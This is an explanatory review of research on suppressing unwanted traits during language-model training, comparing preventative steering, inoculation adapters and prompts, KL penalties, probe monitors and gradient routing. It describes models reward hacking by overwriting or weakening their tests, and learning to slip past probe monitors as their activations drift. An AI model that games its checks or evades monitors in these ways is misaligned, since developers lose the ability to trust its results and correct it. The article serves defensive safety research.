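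The frozen adapter can supply a trait more flexibly than a vector because its contribution depends on the input and enters at many points in the network, while preventative steering adds the same numbers to every token at one layer. In most of Riché and colleagues' experiments, attaching the adapter lowered the initial training loss, as expected from explaining away, whereas the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 2 had raised it.

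Two variants let the model adjust how much the frozen adapter contributes. The gated inoculation adapter multiplies each component of the frozen adapter by a learned number between 0 and 1 that can vary by token. The complementary-gated version also multiplies the new adapter by one minus that number, so the new adapter contributes less when the frozen one contributes more. Developers remove the gates along with the frozen adapter.

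### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues compared these methods on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, using models from five families. "Broad misalignment" here means harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training data.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating levels of confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Broad misalignment from bad medical advice |
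| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Broad misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Broad misalignment from reckless sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Broad misalignment from reckless sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

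To combine the results, they put each trait on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the original model's level. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after undefended training. For example, if clean training raises French from 10 to 90 and a method raises it to 70, the method scores (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.75 for retention. If undefended training raises misalignment from 0 to 60 and the method raises it to 15, the method scores 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25 for the unwanted trait.

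On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the older methods. Concept ablation was worse, and KL regularization was the worst of all, even with the best of three penalty strengths chosen for each pair. The three kinds of adapter did better than preventative steering in different ways:

- The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did.
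- The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait and suppressed more of the unwanted one.
- The complementary-gated adapter suppressed about as much of the unwanted trait and kept more of the wanted one, roughly as much as undefended training.

This ranking is tentative. Riché and colleagues describe the confidence intervals as too wide for firm conclusions beyond these nine cases. Wide intervals are hard to avoid with so few cases. For example, if a method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across the nine, the 95% interval around its average would extend about 0.2 in each direction, a fifth of the whole scale.

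The choice of settings could also have affected the ranking. For the four pairs involving broad misalignment, Riché and colleagues reported the best of three prompts and the best of three vectors but used the first adapter they trained, which favoured the older methods. However, they tried only two steering coefficients, 1 and 5, and used 5 throughout. Grant and colleagues' results changed greatly between coefficients of 1 and 3, so a finer search might have found a better trade-off for preventative steering.

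Africa and Holmes got a less favourable result for adapters. They trained their three larger models on reckless sports advice that also included historical background, the trait they wanted to keep. The inoculation adapter erased that trait, while inoculation prompting with clean examples kept it in about half of the answers or more. They did not test preventative steering or either gated adapter. An adapter's advantage appears to depend on the traits and models.

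### A trait that no prompt can produce

The French cipher shows what adapters can do that prompts cannot. It moves the first letter of each word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9, and so on, wrapping from *z* back to *a*, so "bonjour" becomes "iwwtzge".

Riché and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 answers in enciphered French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without using the cipher, although this training included no plain French. The original model could not write the cipher when told to, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit it.

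Without a defense, the model learned the cipher slowly. The quality of its decoded French, on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. For the adapter methods, the researchers first trained an adapter on about 48,000 enciphered answers from a different collection, then froze it. With each of the three kinds of adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

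Explaining away describes this result well. If the frozen weights already turn words into cipher, the new weights only have to supply French words, and the model still produces French after the frozen weights are removed.

Preventative steering also did well on the cipher, which is harder to explain. The steering vector came from prompts the model could not follow, and too few answers passed the usual filter, so Riché and colleagues kept the pairs of answers with the largest differences in score. Such a vector is very unlikely to have given the model the ability to encipher text. It may have added something simpler that the cipher also needs, such as a tendency to write strings that are not words, or it may have made the cipher harder to learn in some other way.

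The vector worked in one of the other two hard cases, hate speech. Inoculation prompting again failed there, because Qwen2.5-7B refused to write hate speech on request. In the other case, sycophancy in the Gemma model without instruction training, only the adapters had any effect, and it was partial.

Riché and colleagues repeated all nine experiments with two substitute adapters to check whether the adapter's content mattered. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as undefended training in every case. An adapter trained on a different trait, such as capitals when the unwanted trait was broad misalignment, reduced the unwanted trait in several cases, but much less than the right adapter did.

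The random adapter results show that not every fixed disturbance protects the model. Grant and colleagues' random and sycophancy vectors likewise gave little protection against malice. The wrong adapter reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so association may explain part of its effect. This would happen if the model tied part of what it learned to the adapter's presence.

### Adding a direction to improve learning

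All these methods aim to make a model learn less of something. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) have the opposite aim in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. They add a vector during training to help the model learn from its training answers, then remove the vector afterwards.

Before training, they have the model answer each question itself. They run both this answer and the reference answer from the training data through the model, and average the activations over the tokens of each. The vector is the difference:

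*δ* = (mean activation on the reference answer) − (mean activation on the model's own answer)

The vector points from the answer the model would give to the reference answer in the training data. It is applied during training at a middle layer, only on answer tokens, and left out when the finished model is tested. In the version that worked best, each question has its own vector, and the activation is rotated slightly towards the reference without changing its length.

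The following results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning with each question's vector added | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuning with activations rotated towards the reference | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the average vector subtracted | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuning with random vectors added | 54.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then the average vector added during the test | 44.4% |

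Rotation still improved accuracy when averaged over three training runs, from 58.8% to 62.8%. The gain was larger when the reference answers came from a stronger model that wrote out long reasoning. With those answers, accuracy on harder mathematics problems rose from 18.1% to 33.5%, also averaged over three runs.

This seems to conflict with preventative steering, because adding the "evil" vector made a model learn less from malicious answers, whereas adding the reference vector made a model learn more from mathematical ones.

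The conflict mostly disappears once the style and format of the reference answer are separated from what makes it correct. Chen and colleagues propose that their vector mainly supplies the style and format, leaving the weights to learn what makes the answer correct. As evidence, they measured how training had shifted the activations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the shift pointed partly along the vector, but after fine-tuning with the vector, it was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.05. The weights had learned little of what the vector supplied, as explaining away predicts. Accuracy on GSM8K depends on the final answer, not its style, so this did not lower the score.

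Explaining away still does not account for the higher accuracy. Suppose fitting the data requires 3 units of style and 3 of mathematical skill. In ordinary training, the weights learn both. If a vector supplies the style, the weights learn only the 3 units of skill. The skill is the same either way, so accuracy should not change.

Keeping the style out could produce a gain if learning it would use up part of a short training run, or if the style itself does harm. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 36.6% of the harder problems after learning from a Gemma model that answered directly, but only 11.8% after learning from the same model with long reasoning switched on. A small model may pick up the habit of long reasoning without the ability to use it well. If so, the vector helps by keeping that habit out of the weights, which would make this a form of preventative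 steering. Comparing the length and style of the finished models' answers would test this.

The reference vector made no clear difference on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. Chen and colleagues compared it with a second direction, which runs from the activations on failed solutions to those on solutions that passed the tests. The cosine between the two was about −0.45, so the reference vector pointed partly away from working code. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the passing direction added instead, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.0%.

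Explaining away would predict the reverse, because a vector that supplies "passing the tests" should leave the weights less to learn about passing them. But the gain is six problems out of 500 in a single run, so it is weak evidence against the account. The passing direction may also represent something else, such as problem difficulty, because the model's solutions pass more often on easy problems.

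The strength of the intervention also matters. Rotating the activations fully to the reference direction reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, and adding the vector at every layer at the usual strength made the model give empty or cut-off answers to about 92% of the problems. Strong "evil" vectors also blocked the learning of capitals. Explaining away accounts for why a direction hinders the learning of whatever it supplies, but not for why a strong one seems to hinder the learning of other things too.

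Chen and colleagues also used a direction in reinforcement learning without adding it to the activations. They adjusted the advantage of each incorrect rollout according to how far the rollout lay along a direction for correct answers, so that a group of entirely wrong rollouts could still provide a training signal. On GSM8K, average accuracy over three runs rose from 77.6% to 78.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

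### Preference data with tangled concepts

Most of these experiments use data built around one known trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues instead used Dolci, a large public collection of preferred and rejected answers that developers use to train real models, so they first had to find out which unwanted traits models learn from it.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. These differences predicted how training would change Llama-3.1-8B, accounting for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes (*R*² = 0.9). A developer could use this kind of audit to decide which traits to guard against.

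The audit showed that Dolci taught models to comply with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusal instead, which gave them another way to test explaining away. If adding a concept during training leaves the weights less to learn, making the concept less likely should leave them more to learn. In the one-number model, a vector of −2 would leave the weights to learn 5 instead of 3.

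Steering on the preferred answers did not work well for Bhalla and colleagues. After training, the refusal vector had less effect on the model than before, even when they recomputed it. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention because the data were pushing it in the opposite direction. Adding the refusal direction on the rejected answers worked better, because the vector then accounted for the refusals there. Penalties based on concept scores worked better still, but inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

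Formatting was a simpler target, because a program can count bold text, tables and emoji. Preference training made all of these more common. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one kind of formatting, most methods suppressed the others as well. The direction for each kind apparently represented decorated text in general. In the mathematical argument for explaining away, the reward is a sum of independent concepts, but these kinds of formatting were not independent.

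The hardest cases were habits that appeared only in certain contexts:

- flattering users who proposed speculative ideas in physics
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- inventing links to resources on sensitive topics

Preference training strengthened all four habits. Bhalla and colleagues reported the best of their methods for each one. On average these methods reduced the habits, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Flattery, for example, was hard to reduce because the model was already sycophantic before preference training. The data also contained few clear examples of it outside physics, so there was little in the training signal for any method to remove.

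## Tests on reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far used training answers that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data in batches, and what it learns from one batch changes what it writes in the next. This makes the effect of adding an unwanted direction hard to predict. At least one study has tested it directly, but most researchers who have used such directions in reinforcement learning have used them to detect or penalise hacks.

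### When the model writes its own training data

A developer who adds a vector during reinforcement learning has to choose whether to apply it while the model generates rollouts, while the software computes the update, or both.

Adding a hacking vector during generation produces more hacks, which the reward then reinforces. The risk is greatest for hacks that the model would rarely find without the vector. In the environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built for *Steering RL Training*, the small open model Qwen3-4B tampered with its tests in 0.09% of answers before training. At that rate, with 16 rollouts per prompt, about 1.4% of groups would contain an attempt, compared with about 81% if a vector raised the rate to 10%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify hacking that starts from a small amount of contaminated data.

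More hacks do not always mean a stronger push towards hacking, however, because GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. Suppose every hack earns 3.5 points and every other rollout earns 0.5:

| Hacks in a group of 16 | Advantage of each hack | Sum over all hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A vector that raises the number of hacks from 1 to 8 doubles the total push. A vector strong enough to make every rollout a hack removes the push, but the model then learns nothing about the real task from that group either. The table also omits explaining away, which may make each hack change the weights less, and the arithmetic doesn't show which effect is larger.

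Adding the vector only during the update keeps hacks as rare as they were, but it makes the data off-policy, meaning that the model being updated is not the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO allows for small mismatches of this kind. It multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the model being updated ÷ probability under the model that wrote the rollout

It also excludes tokens whose ratio has already moved too far in the direction the update would push it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) excludes tokens with a positive advantage when their ratio is above 1.28, and tokens with a negative advantage when their ratio is below 0.8.

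The vector might raise the probability of a token in a hack from 0.1 to 0.3, a ratio of 3. The token then has no effect on the update if the hack earned a high reward, and counts three times as heavily against the hack if it earned a low one. Both effects would protect the model from learning the hack. But the vector might also lower the probability of a token in honest code from 0.3 to 0.1. That token would then count only a third as much when the code works and not at all when it fails, so the model would learn the real task from distorted data. Recomputing the older probabilities with the vector in place would make every ratio start at 1, but the rollouts would still come from the model without the vector.

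### A direct test of preventative steering

Ward and colleagues compared their own method, gradient routing, with preventative steering. They used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it could answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns its solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can therefore cheat by making the test accept anything, deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or substituting an easier problem.

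The experiments started from a copy of Qwen3-8B that had already been exposed to some hacking in supervised fine-tuning and hacked 4.7% of the time. Ward and colleagues computed a hacking direction from this model's activations on hacks and honest answers. They added it during 200 steps of GRPO, at the layer where adding it before training had caused the most hacking.

Preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than one trained with gradient routing. Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, again letting the models edit the tests. The hack rates below add together five kinds of cheating:

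| Training on Countdown-Code | HumanEval: hacks | HumanEval: task score | LeetCode: hacks | LeetCode: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 60.5 | 11.5% | 28.7 |
| No defence | 29.2% | 44.6 | 62.9% | 19.5 |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3 | 42.6% | 19.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1 | 24.8% | 26.3 |
| Gradient routing | 1.2% | 68.9 | 9.9% | 31.3 |

The vector prevented roughly a third of the hacking that carried over to new problems. On LeetCode, nearly all of the reduction came from rewriting tests to accept anything, which fell from 19.2% of answers to 1.7%. Hard-coded answers stayed about as common, at 34.7% compared with 31.2% without a defence. The vector may have represented tampering with tests better than cheating in general. It also left the model worse at both sets of problems than before reinforcement learning.

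This is evidence that preventative steering can reduce reward hacking, but it's only weak evidence of how well the method could work. Each comparison method had only three runs, and two of the three undefended runs collapsed, so the baseline is unstable. Ward and colleagues do not report the vector's strength or whether it was active during generation, and the arithmetic above suggests that both matter. Their rule for choosing a layer may also have been poor, since the layer that brings out the most hacking may not give the most protection.

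### An environment for overwriting tests

Other methods have had more thorough testing, much of it in the 2025 environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt included the name of the function that would check the answer, but did not mention that the model could replace that function by defining another with the same name. Correct code earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

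Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. By the end of training, it hacked 79% of the test problems. In another 14%, it gave a correct answer but replaced the checking function anyway, so it tampered with the test on about 93% of problems. Training without the loophole produced almost no hacking.

*Steering RL Training* compares two ways to use a monitor, meaning any system that flags suspected hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged rollout's reward, while screening drops the rollout from the update. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly worse because it didn't discourage related behaviour. The model tried to replace the checking function more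 and more often, even though no successful hack contributed to the update.

Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also flipped 10% of the perfect monitor's labels. With penalties, one of three runs then broke out into hacking, for an average of 15%. The rewards explain how this can happen. A hack that the monitor catches keeps only the 0.5 points for formatting, while one that it misses earns 3.5:

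0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so a model that rarely solves the problem still gets more reward by hacking. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

One of the monitors was a linear probe, which is close to a concept direction. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and flags the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The researchers trained it on the original model's activations for labelled hacks and honest answers. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three runs with penalties learned to hack, and only one did with screening. A language model acting as judge was about 50% accurate but caught 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some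 protection, but two of the three runs with screening learned to hack.

Inoculation prompting was far less predictable. Some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also hurt coding performance the most.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found similar variation in the same environment. They trained Qwen3-4B under a system prompt and tested it under four different ones. Without a defence, the model hacked 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the test prompt. With inoculation prompting, the rate fell to 23.3% under one test prompt, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points between runs, but was between 39% and 45% under the other three. Inoculation prompting also lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added.

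Zhao and colleagues got much better results from a form of KL regularisation. They rewarded the model's answers under the training prompt, but penalised it for departing from its original behaviour only when it answered without a system prompt. Hacking was at most 0.2% under every test prompt, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without any defence. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the hacking but prevented most of the improvement in coding.

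KL regularization succeeded here, although it was the worst method in Riché and colleagues' supervised experiments. Every training answer in those experiments displayed the unwanted trait, so the penalty had to work against all of them. In reinforcement learning, the reward can reinforce a hack only after the model happens to produce it. A penalty that keeps the hack rare may therefore prevent the reward from ever reinforcing it, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues propose. By the same reasoning, a vector that makes the hack common during generation removes this protection.

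### When models learn to get past the monitor

The linear probe's success in 2025 was based on three runs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the same environment again, with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. This time they trained their standard probe on data from outside the coding environment, as a developer who had not yet seen the hack would have to do. With penalties from this probe or from a large language model judge, the model being trained still learned to hack in most runs.

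A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels, and these matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so training rewards the hacks it misses, whereas random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn.

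With the probe, this happened in two stages. The model first shifted towards answers that the probe would have scored wrongly even on the original model's activations. Later the activations changed, so the probe scored the same text lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training changed the representation the probe relied on even though the probe only affected the reward and no gradient passed through it.

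A probe trained on hacks from three earlier undefended runs did much better. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the same order of training data, none learned to hack and the activations did not drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with a new order, but its scores in those runs drifted down by 0.32, so a model can learn to evade a probe even while its hack rate stays low.

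Preventative steering does not create this incentive, because the vector doesn't affect the reward and the model gains nothing by hiding. But the drift shows that the internal representation of hacking can change during reinforcement learning, so a vector computed before training could become a worse match for the behaviour it is supposed to supply. None of these runs added a vector, so it's unknown how much that would matter.

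### Penalising a shortcut direction

Wu and Tang, whose models could also overwrite their tests, used a direction for shortcuts to change the reward. They trained Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems. Hacking developed in three phases, which appeared in five runs of each model:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their new tests still made real checks that their own code failed.
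- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated.

Wu and Tang suspected that the return to hacking depended on how rarely honest solutions earned reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never entered the last phase, though Llama still did. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the cap changed only how much reward came from honest solutions. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking with easier problems.

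Activations moved further along the shortcut direction as hacking increased, but stayed level when the model was trained without access to the tests. Movement along the directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely.

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of rollouts that lie unusually far along the shortcut direction. If *s* is a rollout's position along the direction, its standardised score is:

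*z* = (*s* − group mean) ÷ max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

Rollouts with a *z* of zero or less keep their reward. For the rest, there are two versions of the penalty, each with a strength *α*:

additive: new reward = reward − *αz*

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − *α* ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)))

GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. The hack rates after training, with *α* = 2 for both versions, were:

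| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: LeetCode solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: LeetCode solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the direction during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

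Wu and Tang measured hacking when the models had access to the tests and problem-solving when they did not, so the models could not raise their solving scores by cheating. The multiplicative penalty also lowered the hacking rate from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

The strength of the penalty seems to matter because it determines whether a hack scores higher than an honest failure. For example, a hack that earns 3.5 points and has a *z* of 1 is left with 0.94 points under the multiplicative version with *α* = 1, still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. With *α* = 2, it is left with −1.62. Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when *α* rose from 1 to 2. The additive version with *α* = 2 leaves the same hack 1.5 points, which fits its weaker result compared with the multiplicative version at *α* = 2. By this reasoning, though,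 it should also have done worse than the multiplicative version with *α* = 1, and it did not.

The penalty depends on a comparison within each group, so it can miss hacks and penalize correct answers. If all 16 rollouts hack, those below the group's average keep their full reward. If none do, a correct answer slightly above average loses all of its reward, because with *α* = 2 any positive *z* makes the multiplier negative. The penalty still did little harm when the tests were off limits. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with it, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training.

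Removing any positive component along the shortcut direction while the model generated its rollouts worked much less well. Wu and Tang suggest that the weights learned to counteract the removal. The one-number model is consistent with this explanation, because removing a trait leaves the weights more to learn. This is a reason to try adding the direction instead, which Wu and Tang did not do.

The judge, a commercial model called Claude Haiku 4.5, is a more demanding comparison. Wu and Tang asked it only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator, and its results were within 9 percentage points of the multiplicative penalty's in both models. The direction's advantage over a plain judge is uncertain because the results table omits variation between runs, and hacking outcomes in the 2025 benchmark varied greatly from run to run.

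### Where the score comes from

Wu and Tang's description of where the method reads activations cannot be right as written. They say it reads them at the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a group share the same prompt, and a transformer processes the prompt before it writes any of the answer, so those activations would be identical, every *z* would be zero, and there would be no penalty. Elsewhere, they describe projecting each rollout's own activations, which would make the method work as intended. That is the more likely reading, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which tokens Wu and Tang used.

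The position matters because prompt activations carry information about hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that steering activations on the prompt reduced hacking with less loss of accuracy than steering them on the answer. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking from one to the other. A score at the last prompt token could therefore differ between a model that has learned to hack and one that hasn't, or between a problem that invites hacking and an ordinary one, but it would be the same whether the model then hacked or answered the prompt honestly.

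This affects Wu and Tang's strongest evidence for the direction, an AUC of 97.0 out of 100, which means that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack 97% of the time. Control directions for wordiness, formality and coding style had AUCs between 51 and 57, where 50 is chance. But hacks and shortcut scores both increased during training. If the comparison pooled rollouts from different steps, some of the separation could reflect differences between early and late models rather than between honest and dishonest answers. The control directions make this less likely, though only if their scores also drifted during training.

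A 2026 blog post that Ward and colleagues cite reported a much less favourable result. Its author built directions from pairs of hacked and honest solutions and used them to classify answers from Qwen3-4B in the test-overwriting environment. The answers came from early in training, when the model had just begun to hack. No direction built without labelled rollouts scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 measure. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, and one built from an irrelevant contrast between vampires and werewolves scored as high as 0.37.

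The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because they use different measures. The blog post used F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that get flagged) and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A classifier can have an excellent AUC but a poor F0.5 when hacks are rare. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest answers has an AUC of about 96.5 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. When half of the answers are hacks, its precision is 90% and its F0.5 is 0.90. When only 5% are hacks, most flagged answers are honest, so precision falls to 32% and F0.5 to 0.37.

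The timing also differs. Hacks were plentiful and uniform for most of Wu and Tang's training, whereas the early hacks in the blog post may have been harder to distinguish from clumsy attempts at a solution. The models and the methods of building directions differed as well, so there is no obvious single cause. The early case matters more to a developer, because a direction that detects hacks only after they dominate training can't keep the model from discovering them.

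### Directions that change what a finished model does

A direction can track hacking without influencing it. Inference-time steering can test for influence. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. Their main method limits how far an activation can go along a hacking direction:

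new activation = *h* − max(0, *p* − *τ*)*v*

Here *v* has length 1, *p* is the activation's position along *v*, and *τ* is the limit. With a limit of 3, an activation at 5 moves back to 3 and one at 2 does not change. Limiting activations this way substantially reduced hacking with little loss of the model's abilities, and directions from programming tasks also reduced hacking in tasks that used ordinary language. Some hacking directions therefore causally affect more than one kind of exploit.

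Meek and colleagues also found that a direction computed from reward hacking can represent more than the tendency to hack. They computed one direction for passages in which the model decided to hack and another for passages in which it decided not to, each compared with the rest of its reasoning. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so both partly represented something common to the two kinds of passage, perhaps that the model was about to finish the task. Meek and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part. Adding the hacking direction during training without this subtraction would supply the shared part as well as the tendency to hack.

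### Directing hacks into weights that developers delete

Gradient routing, the method Ward and colleagues developed, gives hacking a separate place in the network. Their version works as follows:

1. They attach two new adapters to a frozen model, a "retain" adapter for wanted behaviour and a "forget" adapter for hacks.
2. The model generates rollouts with both adapters active.
3. If a monitor flags a rollout as a hack, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other rollouts update both adapters.
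4. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains alone on separate programming problems that have no loophole.
5. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

The monitor determines which weights change but never alters the reward, so the model gains no reward by evading it. This matters most when the monitor misses some kinds of hacking. In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used a monitor that caught only tests rewritten to accept anything. With penalties from this monitor, the model stopped using that hack. It instead learned to delete the rule about using each number once, which it did in about 26% of answers without the monitor detecting it.

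With gradient routing, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the total hacking rate fell to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before reinforcement learning, and the model's solve rate was at least 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When they instead updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, about 22% of answers were still hacks, so most of the protection came from the routing itself.

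Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why undetected hacks did not take hold. A model that already earns full reward from one hack gains little by discovering another. The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks less surprising, an effect called explaining away. Finally, updates from undetected hacks may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already has. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for the last two reasons limited.

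The first of these reasons also applies to preventative steering in reinforcement learning. Frequent hacking during training may do no harm, and may even prevent worse hacks, if whatever the model learns from it disappears before deployment. The forget adapter learns along with the model and can absorb a hack as it develops. A fixed vector stays the same throughout training, so anything the model learns about carrying out a particular hack has to go into weights that the developer keeps. This could be one reason gradient routing did better in the direct comparison, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

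The blog post also describes an attempt to replace the monitor with a hacking direction. In the first experiment, hacking in the deployed model fell from 32.3% to zero, but the irrelevant vampire direction also brought it to zero, and a random direction brought it to 9.4%. To save time, the author had added hacks written by another model to each early batch, while the honest attempts came from the model in training. Almost any meaningful direction could distinguish the two models' outputs, so the experiment did not test whether the hacking direction detected hacking.

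In a corrected version with no borrowed hacks, the author used the direction only to set the starting values of two adapters, one leaning towards hacks and the other away from them. No monitor sorted the rollouts. The model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters and 19.5% after the author reset the hacking one, a relative reduction of 63%. Reversing the direction gave almost the same result (22%), so most of the reduction may come from removing half of what the model had learned, whatever the direction represented. The tests used only 32 problems, too few to tell whether the small difference between the two results is real.

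Gradient routing with labels also has limits. When only half of the Countdown-Code prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well. In six toy environments with a very small model, routing suppressed hacking better than penalties or filtering, but the outcome could depend on which hacks the monitor caught. In an arithmetic task, the model hacked about 60% of the time when the detectable and undetectable hacks were swapped. In a sorting task designed to strongly favour hacking, every rollout eventually became a hack, leaving no honest answers for the retain adapter to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model an incentive to attempt honest answers.

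## What remains once the vector is removed

A developer who deletes the vector after training wants the protection to last. "Lasting" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The trait stays low in ordinary tests | Scores on standard questions from the trained model, running without the vector |
| The trait stays low in unfamiliar contexts | Scores under many other prompts, formats and tasks, including some that resemble the training data, compared with the original model's scores under the same conditions |
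| The trait stays low through months of real use | Repeated checks of a deployed model's conversations, ideally alongside a similar model trained without the vector |

Research on preventative steering has mostly used ordinary tests. Most of what researchers know about unfamiliar contexts comes from work on prompts and adapters, so conclusions about vectors in those contexts are partly inferred.

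### Ordinary tests

The standard tests are run without the vector. Grant and colleagues removed it from the model before measuring a malice score of 33.3, compared with 91.7 after undefended training.

How much of the trait remains depends on the data, the strength of the vector and the model. On a milder set of malicious answers, the trait score was 34.3 after undefended training and 1.3 after training with the vector at a coefficient of 2. On the harsher set, even a coefficient of 9 left scores of 12.7 in Qwen3-4B, 22.8 in Qwen2.5-14B and 23.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's answers were also less coherent, with a coherence score of 78.6 compared with 90.6 after undefended training.

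Grant and colleagues also looked at what training had left inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the malicious training conversations through four versions of the model, with no vector or protective instruction in place, and measured how far the activations at layer 20 lay along the "evil" direction:

| Model | Shift from the original model | Malice score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.0 |
| Undefended training | +5.7 | 91.7 |
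| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

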